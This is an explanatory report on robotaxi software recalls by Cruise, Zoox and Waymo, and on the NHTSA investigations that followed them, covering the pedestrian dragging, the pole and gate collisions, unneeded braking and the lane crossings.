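Cruise had programmed its cars to search up to 100 feet for a place to pull over, but this one stopped after 20 feet because of a vehicle diagnostic. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, which set off the traction control 3.8 seconds after the impact, and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels. Two seconds later, the accumulated mismatch put the car into a "degraded state", Cruise's term for when a car has registered a failure and is less able to drive. Luu, a writer on software, says in notes on the Quinn Emanuel report that the car's systems had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor.

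Cruise had five such states. The mildest let a car finish its shift, the third required it to pull over, the fourth slowed it gradually to a stop, and the fifth stopped it quickly in its lane. Exponent describes the response here as "an immediate stop", but Koopman reads its documents as showing a gradual one. The timing supports his reading, because the car took three seconds to stop from at most 7.7 mph. Its average deceleration was therefore no more than about 1.1 metres per second squared, while firm braking would be around six.

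The dragging ended because a layer designed to handle broken parts diagnosed a fault that did not exist. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Cruise staff had cleaned the car's sensors and tested their calibration that morning, after the car flagged one camera for recalibration. The car was not in a degraded state just before the crash. Exponent's account gives no indication that the software ever recognised a person under the car, so the car might have kept going if her legs had not held back a wheel.

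### What Cruise recalled

Cruise filed the recall on 2 November 2023 for 950 driving systems, covering two years of driverless software. It said that after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, the Collision Detection Subsystem might have the car pull over when it should stay put. The filing covers only one of the two errors that set the car moving. It omits the mislabelled map and the software's failure to consider a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian.

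Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out how often this could happen. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving a million miles a month could therefore expect one such collision every ten months to eight years. Cruise does not explain how it arrived at the range, but the estimate is more informative than the "exceptionally rare" of the bus and tow-truck recalls.

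The remedy was an update to the subsystem, and Cruise wrote that the updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. By the time of the filing, Cruise had installed the update on test cars with human supervisors, and it promised to update the driverless fleet before returning it to the road. Cruise also paid the pedestrian more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

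Cruise did not point out in its first meetings with state and federal regulators that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and it left this out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledged that this omission was part of the reason.

NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general. In *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), the agency asked how well the software could identify pedestrians in unusual poses, such as after a fall, and how it handled objects too close for some sensors to see. It also asked which fallback manoeuvre each car had selected after a crash, and whether remote staff could tell what the car had hit.

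NHTSA ended the investigation in January 2025 without taking action, according to Claims Journal's *US Closes Safety Investigation of GM’s Cruise Robotaxi Unit* (2025). The agency's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), records 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three with injuries. Cruise had called the October crash its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. The counts may cover different cars or periods, but neither source explains the difference. NHTSA closed the case because the recall dealt with the cars' behaviour after a collision and Cruise no longer operated. The summary contains no finding on whether the cars had been cautious enough before a collision.

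### Stopping in place or pulling over

Cruise designed its cars to pull over after many collisions so that they wouldn't block traffic, and San Francisco had complained loudly about stranded Cruise cars. Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design, though he has no document to prove it. He argues that after detecting a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote assistance and should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under it.

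On 2 October, waiting for remote staff would have caused little delay. The car first stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and staff were connected by about five seconds, so it would have waited about three seconds plus the time they needed to understand the scene. Waiting may be riskier after a collision between two cars on a fast road, where traffic behind may be the greater danger. If the connection were lost, a waiting car would also block the lane until a crew arrived.

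Cruise's software distinguished between kinds of collision and could respond with an emergency stop, but it allowed the car to pull over after a side impact with a possible person. That is safe only if the car can reliably tell a side impact from a frontal one. To do so, the car relied on the position of an object that was too close for the relevant sensors to detect properly. If Cruise had made its cars stay put after any contact with a possible person, mistaking a frontal impact for a side impact would not have mattered.

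Koopman criticizes the Cruise car's behavior starting well before the impact. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its prediction model estimated that she would be gone when it arrived. Exponent describes that model as based on deep learning, a form of machine learning, but this does not mean that the subsystem Cruise recalled also used machine learning.

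Koopman considers this acceleration inconsistent with California's traffic law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action necessary for the pedestrian's safety. This is debatable, since the law allows for other action and the prediction was correct, as the pedestrian left the lane more than five seconds before the car reached her. His stronger argument is that accelerating towards a person based on a prediction leaves less time to react to anything unexpected.

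He also objects that the software in effect stopped accounting for a person whom another car had just hit a few feet away. Cruise staff had dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an accident as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Engineers could have made the car slow down whenever a person it was tracking suddenly disappeared nearby, even if they could not reasonably have been expected to foresee this exact sequence. The software too readily dropped a person who was still close by, which was the opposite of its error on Haight Street, where it had relied too much on its estimate of a hidden object.

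According to Koopman, Exponent also applies different standards to the car at different points in its account. Exponent accepts that the car accelerated towards a pedestrian because a computer can be confident that the lane will be clear, but it judges the car's failure to brake in time against human reaction times. Koopman treats the crash as an example of functional insufficiency. He adds that J3016 does not require a minimal-risk condition to minimize the remaining risk, despite the name. He argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early.

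Quinn Emanuel puts more emphasis on the Nissan's driver, who fled, and writes that the accident would never have happened without that driver. Koopman calls this "narrowly true". It explains how the pedestrian came to be in the road, but not why the robotaxi started moving again after it had stopped.

### A robotaxi that set off beside a fallen rider

On 8 May 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was turning at a San Francisco junction and braked to give way. The rider of an electric scooter ran into it and fell directly beside it. The robotaxi was stopped at the time of contact, according to a company statement quoted by NBC Miami. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Issues Second Software Recall This Month After San Francisco Crash* (2025) reports that the robotaxi then began to move, continued its turn and stopped without touching the rider again. The rider had minor injuries and declined medical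 attention.

In the recall report that NHTSA published, Zoox says its software may stop detecting a person who is lying at certain places immediately next to the car, and the car may then drive off. Zoox does not identify the places. The defect arises when the car is stationary, about to set off, or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second (about 1.1 mph). The recall covers 270 vehicles, both robotaxis and converted test cars with drivers, and software in use from August 2024 to 7 May 2025.

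Zoox says the risk does not exist at higher speeds, for two reasons. First, it considers the software highly unlikely to lose track of a person while the car is moving. Zoox does not explain why, but movement changes the sensors' angle of view, so a person may not stay hidden for long. Second, a separate impact detector would alert the remote staff if the person had been in a collision with the car.

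The second reason is hard to reconcile with the events of 8 May, when the robotaxi moved after a collision. Zoox does not disclose whether the impact detector registered the scooter, which may have hit the car too lightly. Even if it did, the filing describes a system that notifies people for "closer review" and does not mention holding the car in place. A person needs at least a few seconds for that review, but a car accelerating gently, at one metre per second squared, passes the threshold of 0.5 metres per second after half a second, when it has moved only 12.5 centimetres. The speed range in the filing therefore describes the moment the car sets off, when a remote operator has almost no chance to intervene.

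The description of the defect strongly implies that the software had lost track of the rider on 8 May, but Zoox does not state this outright. Zoox also does not explain why the robotaxi stopped again. The stop would be evidence that the software could recover from such an error only if the robotaxi had detected the rider, and it may have stopped for an unrelated reason.

Zoox suspended all driverless operations after the collision and resumed them on 21 May, once every vehicle in use on public roads had new software. At Cruise, safety staff and engineers asked the day after its crash whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and his chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise did not pause the whole driverless fleet until 26 October. Suspending operations was easier for Zoox,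 which had fewer vehicles and still described its robotaxis as test vehicles, but it kept them from driving without a human on board while the flaw remained.

Zoox's filing describes the remedy only as a software update. Carrier Management (2025) adds that the update, Zoox's second recall remedy that month, improves the tracking of pedestrians near the vehicle and prevents it from moving when someone is close. This remedy is broader than Cruise's, which changed only the response to a collision, because it applies whether or not the car has hit anyone. It also comes close to the rule Koopman proposed the year before. But such a rule works only if the software still has the person on its list of objects, and the original defect was that people were lost from that list. Zoox has not disclosed whether its software now keeps a person on the list after the sensors stop detecting them.

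## A pole, gates and chains that Waymo's cars did not avoid

In 2024, a Waymo car drove into a utility pole that its software had evidently detected, whereas the software in Zoox's 2025 recall could lose track of a person beside the car. Waymo responded with recall 24E-049, which covered 672 driving systems. In May 2025 it filed recall 25E-034, for 1,212 systems, after 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. None of these collisions injured anyone. The second recall was larger because the fleet had grown, not because the flaw was worse, since every driverless car ran the same software.

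### The alley in Phoenix

Late in the morning of 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was driving north along an alley in Phoenix to pick up a passenger. Wooden poles lined both sides. According to The Robot Report, they stood at road level without a kerb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles. As the car began to pull over, it hit a pole on the right at 8 mph.

According to Waymo's crash report, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, the weather was clear and the car was within its operating scope. A vehicle, presumably the Waymo, had to be towed. Waymo mentions "some damage" to the car in its recall filing, while Valdes-Dapena calls it severely damaged in the CNN story *Waymo recalls driverless cars*.

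A car travelling at 8 mph can stop in little more than a metre if it brakes firmly, so the Waymo car could have avoided the pole even if it had reacted very late. Waymo's account of the defect suggests that the software did not treat the pole as something to brake for.

### The damage score and three other conditions

In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) on the pole crash, the company lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

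- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between it and the driveable surface.
- Perception had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over near it.
- There was no other object near the pole that the software would react to and avoid.

Waymo does not define either of the quoted terms. A hard road edge is presumably a line on the map that the planner must not cross, such as a kerb. The damage score sounds like an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Driving software needs such an estimate because sensors also detect leaves, twigs and plastic bags, and braking for all of them would endanger the traffic behind. The planner would treat an object with a low score as something the car could hit without doing much harm.

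Waymo does not disclose how it calculates the score, or whether the score comes from a machine-learned model or a hand-written rule. The score could depend on the object's type, size, apparent material or a combination of these. Waymo also left the cause field of the form blank.

The last condition means that a rubbish bin beside the pole could have prevented the crash, because the car would have steered around the bin. Together, the conditions help explain why the flaw stayed in the fleet for so long. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, but most poles stand behind a kerb, and a car driving down the middle of an alley misses the others.

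### Why the map and perception failed together

According to Waymo, either the map or perception could have prevented the collision. A hard road edge in the map would have kept the car away from the pole whatever the pole's damage score, and a high damage score would have made the car avoid the pole even without the edge. How much protection the two safeguards provide together depends on how often each fails and whether they fail at the same time.

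As a hypothetical example, suppose the map lacks a necessary edge at one utility pole in 100, and perception independently gives one pole in 100 a low score. One pole in 10,000 would then be unprotected. But if perception gives every utility pole a low score, the map is the only safeguard, and one pole in 100 is unprotected. Waymo has not published either rate.

Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, believes that the perception software scored every utility pole too low. He suggests that it detected the pole and classified it correctly. In his explanation, each type of object has an attribute for whether the car may hit it, and someone mistakenly set this attribute to allow hitting utility poles. He presents this mechanism as speculation and the simplest of several possibilities. He is shocked that such a mistake could survive reviews, simulation and road testing.

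The filing supports only part of Koopman's reading. A damage score implies that the perception system had detected an object, but not that it had recognised a utility pole. The score would also have been low if the system had misclassified the pole as something flimsy. Waymo also lists the low score as a separate condition, which would be redundant if every utility pole received one. This is evidence against Koopman's reading, but it is weak because the list also covers "pole-like" objects, which may have had different scores.

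Koopman also argues that the map was correct, because the whole surface of the alley was driveable except where a pole stood, and that changing the map was a workaround. In its filing, however, Waymo describes the map work as ensuring that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which implies that the old map did not. Koopman is right, though, that a better map is not enough, since a car must also avoid poles installed after the map was last updated.

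This gave Waymo a good reason to change both the map and the software. The map update protects the car at known poles even if perception misjudges them, and the software update should help at poles that the map lacks. Waymo started on the map on the day of the crash, installed the new software between 29 May and 3 June, and had the new map on every car by 6 June. It listed both the map and the software as recalled components, whereas Cruise had left its mislabelled map out of its recall after the pedestrian crash.

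The Robot Report writes that the software update corrects the low damage score. In the filing, Waymo says only that the update improves the response to poles, which could also mean that the planner now keeps its distance from them regardless of the score.

### A pullover to collect a passenger

Koopman guesses that the car could have driven straight down the alley without trouble. On this view, the problem arose because the car was pulling over and there was a pole where the map showed a safe place to stop. The filing is consistent with this, since Waymo gives a pullover as its example of how a pole could be in the car's path.

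Koopman also draws a wider lesson about testing. He argues that problems often appear in unusual modes of operation, including recovery from a failure, when broken equipment may make the task harder. That may well be true, but this crash provides no direct evidence for it, because the car was making an ordinary stop for a passenger and Koopman sees no sign of an equipment malfunction.

Waymo has not disclosed whether its minimal-risk manoeuvre uses the same map and damage score to choose where to stop. If it does, a car pulling over because of a fault could have hit the same pole, and the crash would be more directly relevant to fallback layers.

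### An investigation into objects in plain view

NHTSA was already investigating Waymo when the car hit the pole. It had opened investigation PE24016 on 13 May 2024, based on 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. Cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, and others had driven in opposing lanes or entered construction zones. The agency wanted to know how well the system detected and responded to traffic controls and avoided stationary and "semi-stationary" objects.

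Ten days later, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), which added nine incidents. The last was the pole crash two days before the request, for which NHTSA cited an online video. In another incident, captured on video, a Waymo car repeatedly left its lane while following a towed tree. NHTSA wrote that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". It asked Waymo to explain the software's decisions in each case and to supply video showing the car's planned path alongside its predictions for other road users. Waymo could ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential.

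NHTSA continued its investigation on 11 June, one day after Waymo filed the pole recall, by issuing *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024). The request covered any contact with a stationary object or vehicle that caused damage or injury, or could reasonably have done so. NHTSA also asked whether each car had been in a degraded state, how Waymo chose which private properties to map, and how its cars handled traffic controls that were moved after mapping.

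### Sixteen collisions with barriers

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), NHTSA had cited seven collisions with chains or gates between 4 December 2022 and 25 April 2024, and Waymo then told the agency about nine more with these types of barriers that happened between 28 February and 11 December 2024.

Waymo describes the defect much more vaguely than it did for the pole. It attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded to the detection. The fault could therefore lie in perception, prediction or the planner, and it may differ from one collision to the next. The cause field is again blank.

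Two crash reports reproduced on Platform Aeronaut describe gates that began closing as a car approached. In the first, from the investigation's initial list, the right side of a car in Los Angeles touched an automatic gate at 8 mph in February 2024. In the second, a gate at a residential community in Scottsdale, Arizona, hit both passenger-side doors of a car that had approached at 10 mph that August.

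Platform Aeronaut describes two collisions in which a Waymo car responded to a gate but still made contact with it. In a second Scottsdale collision that August, the car slowed and moved left as a gate closed, but the gate touched a sensor. In December, a car in Los Angeles stopped correctly for a lowered gate arm. When the arm rose for another vehicle, the Waymo car tried to follow, but it misjudged how long the arm would stay up, and the arm came down on its front. It is unclear from these reports whether the August and December collisions are among the nine that Waymo counted.

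Other collisions involved barriers that may not have been moving. Platform Aeronaut has a report of a car that hit a partly open gate at 2 mph while entering a driveway in Phoenix in May 2024. An NHTSA presentation (2026) quotes a report of a Level 4 car from an unnamed company that hit a chain hanging across part of a parking lot. A chain is probably harder to detect than a gate or a pole because it is thin and blocks little of the view behind it.

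### Why Waymo filed six months after the fix

Waymo initially treated the improved software as ordinary development, and began installing it on 7 November 2024 but did not file the recall until May 2025. It says its safety processes had already identified these barriers as "an area for improvement" and that updates were under way when NHTSA opened its investigation.

Meanwhile, Waymo and NHTSA were discussing how to evaluate the "comparative risk" of autonomous vehicles. Waymo gives no details, but presumably one question was whether to compare its cars with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers.

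That result is relevant because hitting a pole or a gate is usually a single-vehicle crash. But it does not show whether the software had a defect. A car can crash less often than people do overall and still repeat a mistake that a competent driver would rarely make, and NHTSA's complaint was about that kind of mistake.

On 1 May 2025, Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct the recall "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations", and the company filed on 12 May, seven working days later. That exceeds the limit of five working days if the board's decision counts as determining that a defect existed, but Waymo does not disclose whether it does.

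According to Wessling (2025), in *Waymo updates 1,200+ robotaxis in software recall*, Waymo said the November update had resolved the underlying issue and the recall affected no vehicle then on the road. In the filing, Waymo claims only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, about a month after Waymo began installing the update and two weeks before it finished. Waymo does not say which version that car was running, so it is unclear whether the collision happened with the new software.

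NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 July 2025, after 14 months, without further action. The agency cited both recalls and its analysis of the available data (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*).

By then the agency had counted 367 incidents, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to Asianet Newsable (2025) and *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Much of the increase from the original 22 probably comes from the broader definition in the June request. The two recall filings describe only 17 collisions in total, and neither mentions the parked vehicles that were part of NHTSA's original concern.

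### Was the first fix too narrow?

The main reason to call the pole recall too narrow is that, when Waymo filed it on 10 June 2024, NHTSA had already cited seven collisions with gates and chains and Waymo was working on the problem. The recall still covered only the software's behaviour around poles. Poles, closed gates and chains are all obstacles that a car can meet at low speed, and a pole that the perception system detects but the planner does not account for would fit the second recall's vague defect description. Collisions with barriers also continued after every car had the pole update.

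That last point fits the opposite reading equally well, since a repair for poles would not be expected to prevent collisions with gates if the causes differ. The causes almost certainly do differ for moving gates. A utility pole is permanent, so Waymo can draw a hard edge around it on the map. The same edge across a gateway would keep the car out even when the gate was open. The car has to judge whether the gate is open and will stay open long enough, and the reports from Scottsdale and Los Angeles describe errors in this kind of judgment. Waymo also mentions neither the damage score nor the map in the second recall, and work on barriers had begun before the pole crash.

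It is less clear why the cars hit chains and motionless gates. If the perception system detected them but gave them low damage scores, the two recalls share a cause, and Waymo could have looked for other objects with scores that were too low as soon as it understood the pole crash. If the system missed the chains, correcting the scores would have made no difference. Waymo's phrase about detection or response covers both possibilities.

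In June 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pole at 1 mph while reversing into a parking space, according to a report on Platform Aeronaut. The manoeuvre was different from the one that led to the 2024 repair, and the cause is unknown, so the collision is not evidence that the repair failed.

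## Unneeded braking, an overconfident prediction and crossed lane lines

Waymo's cars hit poles and gates that they should have braked for or steered around, but robotaxis can also brake hard for dangers that do not exist. Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems for this in August 2024, and Zoox recalled 258 in March 2025 (recall 25E019) after motorcyclists had run into the back of its test cars. Zoox issued two other recalls in 2025 for different errors. In 25E029, a robotaxi steered into a car because its software made an overconfident prediction of that car's path, and in 25E090, Zoox vehicles repeatedly crossed lane lines when they did not need to.

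### Two motorcycles in five days

On 24 April 2024, a Zoox test car with a safety driver was turning right slowly in the Las Vegas area. According to Zoox, the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside the car while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. The motorcycle hit the driver's side of the car's rear bumper. Four days later, another test car was bearing right just after the light turned green in San Francisco, at a junction that Hoodline (2024) identifies as 11th and Bryant Streets. A motorcyclist riding between the lanes came up quickly behind the car and crossed from its left to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the rear of the car.

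Claims Journal (2025) reports that both crashes injured motorcyclists, but Zoox's own crash reports differ on the first crash. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-7578* (2024), the Las Vegas rider reported no injury and rode away, while the Zoox safety driver later reported lower back pain. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-7589* (2024), the San Francisco rider appeared to have scraped his hands. Both safety drivers took over only after the car had braked, too late to help the motorcyclist behind.

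Zoox recalled the software for two errors. The first can occur when the car's light has just turned green and a cyclist is in or near the crosswalk beside the car. Some caution makes sense there, because the cyclist may still be crossing or about to set off. Zoox said the software reacted "over-cautiously", which suggests that the car braked harder than necessary.

The second error is a false prediction of a collision, which can occur when a motorcyclist or cyclist approaches rapidly from behind. Braking in this situation usually makes a collision more likely because it closes the gap. It helps only if the rider is about to pass and cut in front. The software may have predicted that a motorcycle moving from left to right would do this, but Zoox has not disclosed the predicted path.

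NHTSA opened investigation PE24015 on 10 May 2024. In a letter to Zoox, *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), it noted that neither car had braked for a road user ahead of it. The agency worried most about people behind the cars, who could not reasonably anticipate the braking. It asked how often the software had braked at more than 0.4 g (3.9 metres per second squared), and what confidence the software had assigned to its predictions before each crash.

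NHTSA closed the investigation on 31 March 2025. It found that Zoox cars had contributed to four collisions, all of which involved vulnerable road users and three of which caused injuries. The agency lists a third crash report whose number is much lower than those of the two from April 2024, so that crash probably happened well before them. Zoox does not mention that crash in its recall chronology.

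Zoox took what it calls "interim containment" measures the day after each April crash but did not disclose what they were. It updated the software on its test cars on 30 July and on its driverless robotaxis on 7 November. It told NHTSA that neither error had occurred again after 28 April and that neither had occurred on the robotaxis. That record is encouraging, but the containment measures were in place for months and may explain part of it. Zoox also argued that neither error was a defect, because the situations were rare and the consequences mild, but it filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position".

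### Cruise and 7,632 hard-braking events

Cruise had been through a similar dispute. NHTSA began investigating the company in December 2022 after three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. All three cars had a safety driver. Cruise eventually described three possible reasons for such braking. The software could mispredict the path of the road user behind, the sensors could become less precise at very close range, or the software could react wrongly to something ahead that was unrelated to the road user behind.

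Cruise listed no cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), although these three reasons appear in the defect description. The company wrote that updates to perception, prediction and planning had significantly reduced the risk. The recall covers software from June 2021 to May 2024.

In its closing summary, *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), NHTSA counted 7,632 hard-braking events and 10 crashes to which Cruise cars had contributed. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user. Cruise had identified eight collisions that might be related. NHTSA selected the hard-braking events by measures such as the rate of deceleration and did not judge whether the braking was appropriate, so these counts cannot be used to calculate how often unneeded braking led to a crash. Many of the stops may have prevented a collision.

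Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion but filed the recall at the agency's request, to close the investigation. It had presented data, not included in the filing, showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. Even if Cruise was right, a count of hard stops does not show whether the people behind could anticipate them. A human driver who brakes hard is often reacting to something the driver behind can also see, such as a queue or a child near the kerb.

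NHTSA also reviewed cases in which Cruise cars became stuck in the road and found no crashes or injuries among them. The risk depended heavily on where the car stood and whether its hazard lights made it easy to notice. In these data, cars that braked suddenly in moving traffic did more harm than stationary cars.

### When braking is the riskier choice

Braking can cause a rear-end collision, though it seems like the safe default because it reduces the force of a collision with something ahead. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 20 mph with a car 8 metres behind it at the same speed, and the car's driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. Both vehicles can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the robotaxi brakes that hard, it has stopped by the time the driver reacts, and the car hits it at about 18 mph. If the robotaxi slows at 2 metres per second squared instead, the driver has time to avoid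 a collision, and the gap never falls below about 4.6 metres.

A hard stop is worth the risk if a child has run into the road, but not if the road is clear. The software has to choose before the danger is certain, and because real emergencies are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can produce many unneeded stops. If a fleet passes 100,000 cyclists and ten of them swerve into a car's path, software that brakes for all ten and for one in every thousand of the others will make about 100 unneeded hard stops. Engineers can reduce that number by requiring stronger evidence of danger before the car brakes, but the car will then brake later for some of the ten, or not at all.

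A false alarm and a real one can look similar at first. Zoox (2025) reports that on 4 April 2025, a cyclist on an electric bike was waiting at a red light beside an empty Zoox vehicle, at the same San Francisco junction as the second motorcycle crash. The cyclist set off early, rode straight ahead and then veered left into the vehicle's path. The vehicle braked hard, which Zoox considered appropriate, but could not avoid contact. The first error in recall 25E019 also involved a cyclist next to the car at a light that had just turned green. Zoox had installed the remedy five months before the April incident, so the update evidently had not made the software ignore cyclists in that position.

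A robotaxi can also recognise a danger too late. In June 2026, a Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke before braking hard, according to a recall report published by NHTSA.

The same trade-off affects independent collision-avoidance systems. If engineers make such a system more sensitive, it can catch more of the main software's mistakes, but it will also brake more often when there is no risk of a collision. Zoox has not disclosed whether its main software or its separate Collision Avoidance System ordered the braking in San Francisco.

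Braking for a good reason can also lead to a rear-end crash. In June 2025, a driverless Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas slowed almost to a stop at traffic cones that divided the lanes for an event, and an SUV hit it from behind, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-11096* (2025). Zoox does not describe the braking as a mistake, so the crash is not evidence that its remedy failed.

NHTSA has put some of the responsibility on other road users. In a statement quoted by NBC Miami in May 2025, it advised caution near such vehicles, partly because they might "come to an unexpected stop". That advice helps only people who can recognize these vehicles. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA had asked Zoox what labels identified its cars, a sensible question because the test cars were converted Toyota Highlanders.

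### A car that stopped at the edge of the road

At 4:24 pm on 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was driving in the right lane of a road in Las Vegas. A car began pulling out from the right, apparently to cross in front of the robotaxi and turn left. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-10473* (2025), Zoox says the robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered to the right, presumably to pass behind it. The car stopped abruptly instead. The robotaxi braked hard and hit the car's front left corner.

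Zoox said the other car stayed in the shoulder lane, so the robotaxi might have missed it by continuing straight. Its evasive steering probably helped cause the collision. In Cruise's June 2022 crash with an oncoming Prius, the robotaxi also acted on a wrong prediction and ended up in the other car's path.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) covers 270 vehicles and describes a robotaxi approaching another vehicle that edges out of a driveway towards its lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would continue into the lane, plan its path around that prediction, and be unable to respond in time when the other vehicle stopped.

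Zoox's public statement gives a different impression of the other driver than its filing does. In the statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, Zoox described a car "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane, but in the filing it wrote of vehicles that "creep forward". The car may have done both at different moments. The difference matters because a confident prediction is easier to defend if the car was pulling out fast than if it was hesitating.

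Zoox also reported no injuries in the filing. In June, it updated its crash report to add that the other driver had made an injury claim for neck, back and wrist pain.

### Why 95% and 60% call for different plans

Prediction software can give each possible path a probability. The planner needs this number because the most likely path may still be too uncertain to rely on.

Suppose a robotaxi detects a car edging out of a driveway. It can commit to steering behind the car, which carries no penalty if the car drives on but a 100-point penalty if the car stops and the two collide. Or it can slow early and stay in its lane, which avoids that collision either way but carries a 10-point penalty for the delay and the added risk of being hit from behind.

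| Forecast that the car will drive on | Average cost of committing | Average cost of slowing early | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 points | 10 points | Commit |
| 60% | 40 points | 10 points | Slow early |

The car is more likely than not to drive on in both rows, so a planner that considered only the most likely path would commit both times. A planner that uses the probabilities can still choose badly if they are inaccurate. If the software puts the probability of driving on at 95% but only 60% of such cars do, the planner commits and incurs an average penalty of 40 points when it could have incurred 10.

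With these values, committing is the better plan only when the forecast is above 90%. The threshold depends on how bad a crash is compared with a delay. If a crash were a thousand times as bad as slowing early, the threshold would be 99.9%, and even an accurate 95% forecast would be a reason to slow down. A planner that commits too readily can therefore cause the same crash as an overconfident forecast. Zoox blamed the forecast, but it did not publish the forecast's probability or explain how its planner used it.

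A single crash also cannot prove that a forecast was overconfident, since accurate 95% forecasts are wrong about one time in 20. Engineers test for overconfidence by collecting many 95% forecasts and checking whether about 95% of them came true, which is called checking their calibration. Zoox says it confirmed the root cause through analysis, but it has not published any calibration figures.

### Nine days from crash to full service

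Zoox paused all driverless operations after the crash. On 10 April, after simulation and analysis, it concluded that the problem arose only above 40 mph. It resumed service in areas where speeds stayed below that speed and temporarily kept its robotaxis off faster routes in Las Vegas.

Zoox does not explain why the threshold was 40 mph. One likely reason is that a faster car has less time to correct a wrong prediction. Suppose the other car stops 60 metres ahead in the robotaxi's path. At 25 mph, a robotaxi that can brake at 6 metres per second squared has about 4.4 seconds before it must start braking. At 45 mph, it has about 1.3 seconds. Under this explanation, the software's predictions could be just as overconfident at low speed, but the robotaxi would usually have time to correct them.

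The limit allowed most of the service to restart quickly, but it depended on Zoox having correctly identified the dangerous speeds. According to Zoox's chronology, the company confirmed the root cause only on 11 April, the day after the partial restart. It began testing new software that day, installed it on every vehicle on 16 and 17 April, and then resumed full service. Zoox has not disclosed what it changed, so the new software may make less confident predictions or allow more margin for prediction errors.

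The recalled software dates from 1 August 2024, two days after Zoox updated its test cars to stop the unneeded braking. There is no evidence that the update made the software's predictions about other drivers overconfident, although an update that makes a car less quick to brake could in principle have that effect. The software in recall 25E037, for losing track of a person lying beside the car, also dates from August 2024, so the month may mark the start of a major release.

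### Sixty-two unnecessary crossings

On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi took a right turn too wide, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped temporarily in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its driving data for similar events near junctions. By 5 December it had found 62 cases in which a vehicle crossed a lane line unnecessarily, about four a week. None led to a collision. In its report for recall 25E090, which NHTSA published, Zoox named three causes.

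The first was "mislabeled double parked vehicles". Zoox does not say which way the labels were wrong, but it probably means that its software took waiting vehicles for parked ones. Drivers normally go around a double-parked van, even if they have to cross the line. A van waiting in a queue at a red light may look much the same, but a car that pulls out around it can end up facing oncoming traffic with no space to move back in.

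The second cause was unexpected changes of route. If the planned route changes close to a junction, a car may suddenly need a different lane or a sharper turn. The third was "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic", in which the car crossed a line while manoeuvring to keep the junction clear. Only the labelling error is clearly a perception error. The other two causes seem to involve the choice of route or path, so better detection of other vehicles would not necessarily have prevented them.

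Because the causes differed, Zoox addressed some with an update on 7 November and more with another on 19 December. The recall covers 332 vehicles and software in use since 13 March, more than five months before the wide turn in August. Zoox does not mention searching the earlier data, so the number of crossings may well be higher than 62. It also does not disclose how many miles its vehicles drove in the period it searched, or how many crossings happened after the November update, which would have helped show how well that update worked.

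Zoox had suspended driverless service after its crashes in April and May, but it does not report a pause this time. That is understandable because nobody had been hurt, although the vehicles kept driving for almost four months with at least part of the problem unfixed. Zoox says the safety risk arises only in some of the crossings, when the vehicle might stop in front of oncoming traffic and another driver might not notice or react. *Ads software error may cause vehicle to cross center line* (2025), a recall-tracking site's summary, warns that the vehicles may also "drive into" oncoming traffic. Stopping would not have made the vehicle safe if it was still in the wrong lane.

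## Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses

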